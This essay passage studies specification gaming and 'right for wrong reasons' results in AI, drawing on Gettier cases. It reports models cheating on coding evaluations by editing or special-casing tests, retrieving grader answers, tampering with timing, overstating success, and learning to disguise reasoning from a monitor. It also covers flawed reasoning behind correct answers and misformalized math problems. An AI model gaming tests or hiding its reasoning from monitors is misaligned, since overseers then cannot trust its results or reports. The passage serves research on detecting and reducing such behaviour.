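| Organisms play dead, from Lehman and colleagues | The test's inputs never change | Organisms behave alike inside and outside a test | A true measure of replication | Yes |
| Carbon atoms share one point, from Lehman and colleagues | The energy model allows it | Atoms take up separate places | A possible structure | Yes |

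In each case, the cause would still be there if somebody ran the program again, which is the clearest difference from Smith's coins. Only the eating networks fully achieve the visible outcome. They are also the hardest to recognize as failures, because someone who saw only their choices would conclude that they had learned what they were meant to learn.

Agreement also depends on what people wanted. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot whose designers asked for the fastest way to walk with each foot on the ground for a chosen share of the time. They assumed the robot couldn't walk if that share was zero for all six feet. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The researchers counted this as a legitimate solution that exceeded their expectations, although it is at least as strange as falling over. They accepted it because they wanted ways for a damaged robot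 to keep moving, and walking on its elbows served that purpose.

Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped brick on the same spectrum of surprising solutions as AlphaGo's Move 37, an unexpected move in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Whether a solution counts as a success depends on a purpose that the score does not contain. Someone testing a learning algorithm may see the flipped brick as a success because the algorithm found a high score. But for anyone who wants a stack of bricks, the failure is not a matter of taste, because there is visibly no stack.

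### Models that can describe the intended task

By 2025 the programs in these stories were often language-model agents, which write and run code to complete a task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, reports that models from several developers had raised their scores by changing tests or scoring code, or by finding answers meant for checking their work. In one of METR's tasks, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. It instead wrote one that retrieved the correct answer the grader had already computed and interfered with the timing, so that the program seemed to finish almost instantly.

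The boat's program had no information about the purpose of a race, so it could not detect that it was failing. But when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did fit. METR adds that models may treat some tests as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, which would make the models less clearly dishonest.

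An optimizer's output can therefore now come from a system that, like a philosopher, can recognize the gap between the concept and the definition. Philosophers build counterexamples to show that gap. o3 had a reason to use it only because it led to a high score, and an honest solution that got the same score with less effort would have served just as well.

Explaining the intention more clearly did little to stop o3 from planning to cheat. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with no extra instruction, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the difference between 80% and 95%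 is only three runs and could easily be chance.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) leaves less room for argument about what counts as cheating. The researchers changed the automatic tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong. For example, a test might require a program that identifies primes to classify 7 as not prime. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different answers to the same question. The researchers told models to follow the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating them.

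OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of smaller, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests, although the researchers had told them not to. Others wrote programs that detected the test and returned the required answer, or changed how the test compared answers.

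These rates depended heavily on the prompt. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt, but only 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. With the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues let models end the task by asking for human help, which cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. This option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. METR's prompts had mostly told o3 what not to do, while these prompts gave models something else to do. That may explain the larger effect, though the tasks and some of the models also differed.

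Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also made honest performance worse. Averaged over the models, allowing several attempts with feedback raised honest success on SWE-bench from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the conflicting version from 33% to 38%.

### Whether the collections mislead

A sceptic can object that these collections include only the striking stories. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" selection from 90 submissions, and people had little reason to submit cases where the program behaved as expected. The collections therefore cannot show how often such failures happen, and they may make the failures look stranger than they usually are.

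Measured rates resolve much of the first worry. METR found reward hacking in only 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, but in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in all 21 runs. On the rest, it cheated in 18 of 107, or about 17%. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench partly because it could see the whole scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

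The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 on tests in which models look for hidden text by breaking into a computer system. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Every model it had tested for this behaviour tried to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rate over 475 runs per model was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that read the runs may have missed some cheating. Unlike o3 in METR's tests, most models did not admit to cheating afterwards.

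By the end of 2026, measured rates of cheating varied widely between models. In October the nonprofit Center for AI Safety introduced the CheatBench benchmark. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives cheating probabilities from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. In December the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes 25 scenarios testing for reward hacking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

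None of these figures measures how often models cheat in ordinary work, because the testers choose tasks that offer an opportunity to cheat. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld modified programming problems to make cheating easy. *ImpossibleBench* removes every honest way to score. The choice of scenarios probably explains some of the difference between the 4.1% and 11% reported for Claude Opus 5.5. There is less evidence from ordinary use, but Rogero cites the research organization Transluce's analysis of real coding sessions. It found high rates of models overstating their success or weakening checks on their work, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

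Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If an agent had 100 independent chances a day and took each with a probability of 0.8%, it would cheat at least once on 55% of days.

All these models have been through intensive training, yet some take a shortcut more than 70 times as often as others. This also counts against the simple view that optimization always finds the gaps. Rogero calls the evidence on capability mixed. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models did less reward hacking. Cheating evidently depends on how developers train a model and on what the model can do instead.

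However, training can also lower a model's measured cheating rate without making it cheat less. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Rogero cites an OpenAI study in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to disguise that reasoning and kept cheating. The test covers known shortcuts, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that the model rarely cheats or that it uses shortcuts the test misses.

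### Plain shortcuts and strange ones

The second worry about the collections has more force, because most of the failures behind the measured rates are ordinary. Models look for an answer key, edit the test, skip a required check or copy somebody else's work. CheatBench was developed partly from freelance tasks in which an agent might, for instance, use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. A teacher or an employer would recognize all of this as cheating without training in philosophy. Krakovna and colleagues also compare such failures to a student copying another's homework to get the right answers.

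People can cheat like this too. METR's human testers had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the ways the models did. METR says the testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

In the conflicting version of *ImpossibleBench*, the tests might require a program to answer both 4 and 5 to the same question. No program that always gives the same answer can pass, so some models wrote programs that kept track of earlier questions and changed their answers. Out of context, such a program looks as contrived as Martin's electro-fink, which also changes state when somebody tests it. But the program contains no coincidence, and the tests required each of its odd features.

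Other strange results do not involve cheating. Early in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the company had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to replies that mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned such creatures more often, and OpenAI then used some of their replies to train later models. A definition of nerdiness would not include talking about goblins, but the models broke no rule. Their behavior is closer to the repeated baseball stitching in the fooling images than to a copied answer.

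In one programming task, the models METR tested often wrote code to read the answers as if they were available, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit learned in training, but conceded that it was not clearly cheating. It is not a gap case, because looking for answers that don't exist does not earn a high score.

Models' explanations do not always help identify reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping verification or inferring an answer from nearby information. According to Rogero, the model's written reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of reward hacking cases. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Inferring an answer from a nearby clue is legitimate in much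 ordinary work, so whether it counts as reward hacking depends on whether the task was to find the answer or to demonstrate a particular method.

The same question arises when a model looks up a solution. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Rogero reports that the auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A retrieved solution that worked would satisfy a customer who only wanted the bug fixed, but it is a gap case for someone using the benchmark to learn whether the model can fix new bugs.

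## From 2019: right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A model that looks up a known fix instead of working it out gets the right result in the wrong way, and a test that checks only the result can't detect this. Of the cases optimizers find, cases like this are the closest to Smith's belief about the ten coins, which is true, but not for the reasons he believes it.

Right answers reached by wrong reasoning get their nickname in machine learning from Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was relying on subtle facial expressions of the people asking the questions, and he could not answer when he could not see a face.

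Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found image classifiers that worked in a similar way. They studied two classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, both of which did very well on the collection's own test, and calculated how much each part of a picture contributed to its label. For horses, a neural network relied mostly on the horse and its rider. The other classifier, an older type, often relied on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older classifier became much less likely to label the picture "horse". When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse".

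The neural network also relied on a shortcut. Its input pictures had to be square, so the software padded their edges, and the network recognized aeroplanes partly by plain blue padding.

The horse classifier gets its correct labels from a stable cause, as does the imagined classifier that recognized pets by the traces of a phone camera. Both cases are therefore more like the climber's loosened grip than Smith's belief.

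### How a grader supplies the second accident

On the coincidence view, we shouldn't expect an optimizer to produce the luck that makes a Gettier belief true. The best reply is that selection can produce it.

Suppose a student makes a slip in a long calculation. The slip usually spoils the answer, and a teacher who checks only answers marks it wrong. Occasionally a second slip happens to cancel the first, and the teacher marks the answer right. Nothing made the second slip more likely, but once the teacher discards the wrong answers, any slip that would have spoiled a remaining answer has been cancelled by something else. The teacher thus gets the same result as Zagzebski's philosopher, who changes a story until the belief in it is true.

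The share of accepted answers that rest on faulty reasoning depends on how many attempts use sound reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 95% of the time and faulty reasoning 5% of the time. If 60% of 10,000 attempts are sound, the teacher accepts 5,700 sound attempts and 200 faulty ones, so about 3% of accepted answers rest on faulty reasoning. If the problem is so hard that only 1% of attempts are sound, the teacher accepts 95 sound attempts and 495 faulty ones, and the share rises to about 84%, even though faulty reasoning is no more reliable than before.

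The question format matters too. On a four-option multiple-choice question, faulty reasoning might be right 25% of the time. It would then produce 15% of accepted answers on the easier problem and 96% on the harder one.

If the teacher only passes or fails each attempt, more attempts do not change these proportions, because both kinds of pass increase at the same rate.

Ranking the passes does change the proportions, by the same arithmetic that put one worthless answer in 10,000 at the top. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 passes by a fluke, and flukes always rank first, perhaps because they skip steps and the grader scores short answers higher. The top-ranked attempt is then a fluke 1% of the time with 10 attempts, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000.

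More attempts can also raise the share of accepted answers that rest on faulty reasoning across a whole test, even without ranking. Suppose half the problems are like the easier one and half like the harder one. With one attempt at each, the share is about 11%, because few attempts at the harder problems pass. With enough attempts, every problem gets an accepted answer, and the share rises to about 44%.

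### Counting errors behind right answers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a language model on grade-school problems. One version learned from full solutions written by people. The other learned from those of its own attempts that reached the right final answer. The two gave wrong answers about equally often, on 22.3% and 23.5% of problems. Human raters then checked the working behind 200 right answers from each version. They found a mistaken step in 11.4% of cases for the version trained on people's solutions and in 19.8% for the version trained on its own attempts. The raters often disagreed, and if a mistake counts only when both raters found it, the figures are 4.8% and 7.9%.

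One of the flawed solutions is to a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculates six masks a day, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies six by two. The quoted statement is nonsense, but multiplying by two is correct, so the answer doesn't seem lucky.

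Uesato and colleagues expected this problem to be mild in mathematics, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can raise the score, as when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

Harder problems weaken that protection. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested models on three sets of problems, including 90 from the AIME, a competition for strong American school students. They allowed up to 256 attempts at a problem, and for most tests another model helped choose one. People then checked the working. With more attempts, the models got more right answers, and more of them with sound working, but the gap between the two counts persisted. Flawed working was more common behind right answers to harder problems. It was also more common when the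 researchers counted a problem as solved if any attempt reached the right answer, which fits the idea that extra attempts add harder problems to those counted as solved. The study did not include models trained to reason at length.

If the problems are artificial, a program can check the working exactly. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on word problems in which each quantity depends on others in a known way. They trained it only on valid working for problems that needed at most 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems as well. Their program counts working as valid if every step uses the right quantities and correct arithmetic. The percentages below come from their counts for 4,096 problems at each length.

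| Operations needed | Attempts with valid working | Valid working that gives the right answer | Invalid working that gives the right answer | Right answers with invalid working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 41% (20 of 49) | 0.5% |
| 20 | 80.2% | 96.0% | 32% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 42.4% | 93.7% | 32% | 31.6% |

Between 20 and 23 operations, the share of right answers that came from invalid working quadrupled, mainly because valid working became scarcer, as in the example of the teacher. Invalid working was no more likely to give the right answer at 23 operations than at 20. It gave the right answer much more than 5% of the time partly because these problems use only the numbers from 0 to 22, and about 15% of the answers are 0. The 31.6% includes many cases where the program could not parse the working, and the rest make up about 17% of the right answers.

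The researchers also traced why 377 answers to the longest problems were right even though an earlier step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one or give the same result. In another 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. In 20, the error carried through the later steps but did not change the final answer. In one problem, for example, the model calculated that a national park had 15 animals instead of 6. A second park had five more zebra paddocks than the first park had animals, and the question asked for nine times the difference between those two numbers. The difference is five however many animals there are, so the answer was right.

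These cases are the closest matches to Smith's coins that an AI system has produced. The model makes an error, and an unrelated fact makes the answer right anyway. In most of the 234 cases, different numbers in the problem would have exposed the error, just as nine coins in Smith's pocket would have made his belief false. Nothing had rewarded the model for the errors or for the facts that made its answers right. The cases stand out because the researchers looked only at right answers.

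Other measurements give very different rates, partly because they count different things. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the right answers from three small models, but these figures depend on an automated score and the chosen pass mark. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models examined the work of a stronger model that answered 80% of the 2026 AIME problems correctly. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects in the reasoning behind each right answer. It considered an average of 0.17 of these fatal, compared with 2.31 fatal defects for each wrong answer.

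Many reasoning errors also don't affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that models do not use most of their erroneous steps to derive the final answer, though for some models this was true much more often on multiple-choice questions than on competition mathematics. If a right answer rests on other, sound steps, it isn't lucky. Counting right answers that come with flawed reasoning therefore tends to overstate how many are lucky.

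### Flukes and habits

A teacher who filters finished work keeps answers that were right by luck. Training also makes a model repeat whatever passed, and the model can learn a way of reasoning from those answers but not luck.

On the harder problem, only 1% of attempts were sound, but sound attempts were accepted 19 times as often as unsound ones, so they made up 16% of accepted attempts. A model trained to imitate the accepted attempts would reason soundly about 16% of the time. If the teacher filtered the model's attempts in the same way and trained it again, the figure would rise to 78%, and after a third round to 99%.

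There is some evidence that training works this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) found that a model often reached right answers by flawed reasoning before this training. The paper argues that rewarding right answers favours correct reasoning on the training problems, though not necessarily on others. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) treats training with an unreliable grader as natural selection among recurring ways of reasoning. In its model, training improves performance as long as the grader passes correct work more often than incorrect work, and the grader's mistakes mainly slow the improvement.

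A faulty method that passes reliably is the greater danger. In the arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), graders that consistently accepted certain wrong answers could stall training or make performance collapse. The result depended on which errors the grader accepted, not how many.

Even a reliable reward for bad work does not always have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes models trained to write code against tests that always accepted particular wrong programs. After 400 training steps, models trained with stricter tests did only 0.20 percentage points better, which could easily be chance. The wrong programs that earned rewards had not become more common, perhaps because the models seldom wrote them in the first place.

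In mathematics, remembering the answer is one reliable way to be right without reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a small model trained on final answers and sorted its right answers with flawed working into six types. They classed 22 of these answers as numerical coincidences. Their example is simplifying 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which gives the correct answer, 1/4. The same trick turns 36/64 into 3/4 instead of 9/16, so training is unlikely to favour it.

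Another 21 contained what Mang and colleagues call miracle steps, where the right answer suddenly appears after confused working. To find out where these answers came from, they made the model answer without working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They think the model had probably memorized some answers, though their evidence is only a correlation. Training that rewards correct final answers reinforces a memorized answer, because it passes every time the problem appears.

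Leading models of 2025 also reached right answers by flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues gave them 32 questions that their own small model had answered correctly only by flawed reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them by flawed reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them by flawed reasoning. The questions were chosen because they invite flawed reasoning, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

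Designers can try to leave no easy alternative to reasoning. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated logic puzzles with several possible conclusions, only one of which follows from the given facts. Each of the others would also follow if the researchers had not removed or altered one premise. Every option therefore takes about the same effort to check, though a model can still guess.

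Another approach is to reward the reasoning. Mang and colleagues trained a model using a grader with a checklist for each problem, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

It may be hard to tell from rewards alone whether training has reinforced sound reasoning or a shortcut. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that what can be observed during training is not, in general, enough to detect the errors a grader accepts. Their remedy is to audit some responses separately.

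### Clauses met separately

Smith's belief meets the truth and justification clauses of the definition Gettier attacked, but for unrelated reasons. A search can produce the same result without any coincidence if the easiest way to meet each clause is different. Suppose a grader gives one mark for a right answer and another for a convincing argument. The easiest way to earn the first may be to remember the answer, and the easiest way to earn the second may be to imitate a standard proof. A system that does both has a true conclusion and an apparent justification with no link between them, and its argument ends at the right answer because the system already had that answer.

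A model can give a correct answer and cite a document that supports it without having used the document to reach the answer. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training data and then found a document that matched.

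Rewarding right answers does not seem to make models less likely to add citations after the fact. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) uses four sets of questions to compare three search agents, trained mainly on the correctness of their answers, with the models they started from. Eleven of the 12 comparisons showed no reliable difference in how often citations were added after the fact, and in the other the trained agent did it slightly more.

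Puduppully and colleagues deliberately created an extreme case by training a model on problems paired with working from unrelated problems. The model got 82% of ordinary problems right, although its working was always about something else. For a question about a shark's bones, it wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth and then gave the correct answer, 11. A model trained to write no working at all got 88% right, so the irrelevant working evidently didn't help. The method failed on longer problems, and at 15 operations the model was right only about 20% of the time.

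Adding clauses does not necessarily help. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on checklists met more of the listed criteria but could get worse on qualities missing from the list, such as relevance and conciseness. Even in the best case, judges who compared whole answers without a checklist preferred the trained model to its earlier version only 37.6% of the time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that if a grader adds up separate marks, a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the loss with easier ones. The paper considers grouping criteria so that a response earns the mark only if it meets every criterion in the group.

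Grouping criteria stops easy ones from making up for a hard one, but it does not require any link between them. Smith's belief also meets every clause without such a link. If the link matters, the grader has to test for it, for instance by changing the cited document and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Whether these are Gettier cases

A philosopher could object that a shortcut differs from a Gettier case because it works regularly rather than by accident. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Its training images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, and the model learned to use differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above a patient's shoulders.

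Vandenburgh compares this with a person who reads 8:14 on a stopped clock when the time happens to be 8:14. Reading a clock is normally a good method, and the person is unlucky to have found a broken one. With the X-ray model, the method itself depends on luck. Vandenburgh therefore suggests that the X-ray case may be closer to purely statistical evidence, as in a well-known example about a bus crash. One company runs 80% of the buses in a city, so it was probably responsible, but a court learns nothing about this particular crash from that figure.

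This seems right about the horse tags and the remembered answers, which work for a reason that holds from one case to the next. It does not fit the errors in Puduppully and colleagues' problems, which happened to cancel because of the numbers in each problem and not because of any regular tendency in the model.

The other objection is that a Gettier case needs a justified belief, and a classifier may not have beliefs. But its users do, and a user's belief could be a Gettier case. A doctor who relies on a well-tested X-ray model has good evidence for a diagnosis, but the model may have given the right diagnosis only because of how the patient was standing. If the doctor also believes that the model detected signs of disease in the lungs, that belief is false.

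The written working may also differ from whatever produced the answer. Puduppully and colleagues warn that a model may have reasoned usefully internally even when its written working is invalid. Their model that wrote about canned peas must have worked out many of its answers somewhere, since it was right far more often than chance. In such cases the right answer may not be luck, and only the explanation may be faulty.

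As with the looked-up bug fixes, a right answer reached by flawed reasoning is a gap case only for someone who uses right answers to test for sound reasoning. Unlike the boat circling for points, it can look exactly like success.

The reasoning in these cases lacks a link to the truth, and this shows only when conditions change. Many philosophers hold that knowledge has to be safe, meaning the belief could not easily have been false. The stopped clock fails this requirement because the person would also have read 8:14 a few minutes later. The horse classifier fails it when somebody removes the tag, and the X-ray model may fail at a hospital that positions its patients differently. Lapuschkin and colleagues also describe a program that scored endlessly at a pinball video game by nudging the table instead of using the flippers. A real pinball machine would probably have ended the game after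 a few hard nudges.

Such tests work only if someone thinks of the right change to make. The horse classifier had passed the standard test on images that still had their tags, and its score gave no reason to check the corner of the picture.

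## From 2025: proofs that answer the written problem but not the intended one

When a grader passes bad work, it is often hard to tell whether the grader misapplied a good standard or correctly applied a bad one. Mathematicians can distinguish the two failures when a problem is written in an exact formal language, because a computer can check whether a proof solves the problem as written, and experts can judge whether that is the intended problem.

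Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks each step against basic axioms of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The next day, the organization that develops Lean said it had run the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. But no checker can establish that a formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean, so a gap case in this setting is a correct proof of the wrong statement.

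### Seven hundred open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind spent a week running an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 that the site listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and that its built-in AI checker passed 212 of them to people for marking.

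Twelve of the 212 solutions were too ambiguous to mark, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Of those 63, 50 (nearly four-fifths) were valid proofs of something other than what Erdős intended. The remaining 13 addressed the intended problem, but eight of those problems already had a solution in the literature.

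Usually the agent had given a technical term a legitimate meaning other than the one Bloom's site used. The site explains its conventions, but the researchers had not passed them on to the agent. One of their examples is "convolution", a way of combining two sequences into a third. If both sequences consist entirely of ones, the seventh term of their additive convolution is the number of ways to write 7 as an ordered sum of two positive whole numbers, which is six. For their Dirichlet convolution, it is the number of ways to write 7 as an ordered product of two such numbers, which is two. In later terms, the first count keeps growing, while the second returns to two at every prime. A question about the size of a convolution can therefore be hard on one reading and trivial on the other.

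In the remaining cases, the written problem was wrong. Someone had miscopied it or left out a condition, on the website or in Erdős's own papers, and this made it too easy.

Problem 75 shows that a flawed problem can have a nontrivial solution. A graph is a network of points with lines between some pairs, and its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points so that no line connects two of the same colour. The task is to find a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but in which any large finite selection of points includes a sizeable set with no lines between them. Aletheia correctly derived such a graph from a theorem published in 2020. Another of the company's models worked on a stronger version, in which the set without lines must contain at least a fixed fraction of the selected points.

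The researchers discovered that this was not the intended problem only when they consulted outside experts. Erdős had meant to ask for a graph with just ℵ₁ points. He stated the problem correctly in two papers, but Bloom had accurately copied it from a third, where Erdős's wording was flawed.

The solution to the stronger version depends on this omission. The model started from a huge ordered collection, made a point for every pair (x, y) with x before y, and drew a line between (x, y) and (y, z). Any n of these points include at least n/4 with no lines between them. If we toss a coin for each element of the collection and keep only the pairs whose first element came up heads and whose second came up tails, no two kept pairs are connected, because connected pairs share an element that is second in one and first in the other. Each pair is kept with probability 1/4, so some set of tosses must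 keep at least n/4 of the n pairs.

This part works for a collection of any size. But the proof that the graph needs uncountably many colours, which the researchers had to repair, works only if the collection has more than ℵ₁ elements. The graph then has too many points for the problem Erdős meant. The written problem set no limit on the number of points, so that number was an omitted variable of the kind Russell described.

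### Why the wrong problems stand out

Nobody had rewarded Aletheia for finding loopholes. It attempted every problem on the list, and the researchers did not set out to favour flawed versions. But when a flaw makes a problem easier, Aletheia is more likely to find a proof, so flawed versions make up a larger share of the successes than of the attempts.

Suppose, using invented rates, that the agent worked on a flawed or misread version of one problem in ten and solved 70% of those, but solved only 2% of the rest. From 700 problems it would produce 49 solutions to the wrong problem and about 13 to the right one, which is close to what Feng and colleagues found. As with the teacher who checks only final answers, the result depends heavily on how rarely the agent solves the intended problem. The real rate of misreading could be higher than one in ten, because people marked only the solutions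 that the AI checker had passed, so nobody counted the problems that the agent misread and failed to solve.

### How formal statements go wrong

Writing a problem in Lean gives every term exactly one meaning, but it may be the wrong meaning. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, an open library of 7,559 statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open research problems. In a paper also titled *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) define a misformalization as a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one, and they sort the 291 that contributors have corrected by where the error came from.

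| Source of the error | Type | What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols differently from what the writer expected | 9 (3%) |
| Translation into Lean | Semantic | A Lean type or operation has an unexpected feature, such as natural numbers that start at 0 | 103 (35%) |
| Translation into Lean | Misrepresentation | The writer changed or left out part of the original | 140 (48%) |
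| Missing detail in the original | Implicit convention | The original relies on something experts take for granted | 23 (8%) |
| Mistake in the original | Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 (5%) |
| Mistake in the original | Mathematical | The original is not what its author can have meant | 1 (0.3%) |

Translation accounts for 252 of the 291 errors, or 87%. Aletheia read its problems in English, so it could not encounter translation errors, which helps explain why conventions caused most of its trouble. The table also counts errors that no prover exploited.

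One implicit convention appears in a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems. The problem concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. If you add each member of one set to each member of the other, must at least one of the sums be composite, meaning a product of smaller whole numbers? Green meant large N, as a mathematician would assume, but the Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. If N is 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the answer to the written question is no.

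A semantic error involving zero could have had wider effects. A group has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, at most C × nᵈ of its elements are within n steps of the starting element for every n ≥ 1. The integers are an example. Counting in steps of 1, there are 2n + 1 integers within n steps of zero, which is at most 3n when n ≥ 1. But at n = 0 the count is 1 and 3n is 0. The Lean definition also required the bound to hold at n = 0, which no infinite group can satisfy, so any conjecture about all groups of polynomial growth would have become a claim about finite groups only.

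That definition wrongly left out real instances. A search for high scores normally avoids this kind of failure, but here the definition is part of a larger statement, and leaving out the difficult groups makes that statement easier to prove.

The only mathematical error in the table is in Erdős's problem 728. The problem is to find numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Both a and b must be larger than some fixed fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than C log n, for a given constant C. If a and b both equal n, the first condition holds because n! × n! divides itself. The sum a + b is then 2n, which exceeds n by more than C log n when n is large. The original statement omitted an upper limit that keeps a + b close to n, and that limit rules out this solution for large n.

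Problems that ask for a value have a further weakness. Firsching and colleagues point out that Lean can confirm that an answer leads to a valid proof, but not that the answer is mathematically meaningful. For example, a system asked to find the smallest number with some property could define its answer as "the smallest number with that property". This answer is correct if such a number exists, but it only restates the problem.

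Many errors do not make a problem easier to prove. An audit of 100 statements from the library found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven of these were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove. The other three weakened the intended claim, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut. A search for proofs would therefore find few of the errors. But on open problems, a prover can usually also succeed by disproving the statement, so an error that makes the statement false can produce an easy success, as in Green's question at N = 1.

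### Using provers to find the errors

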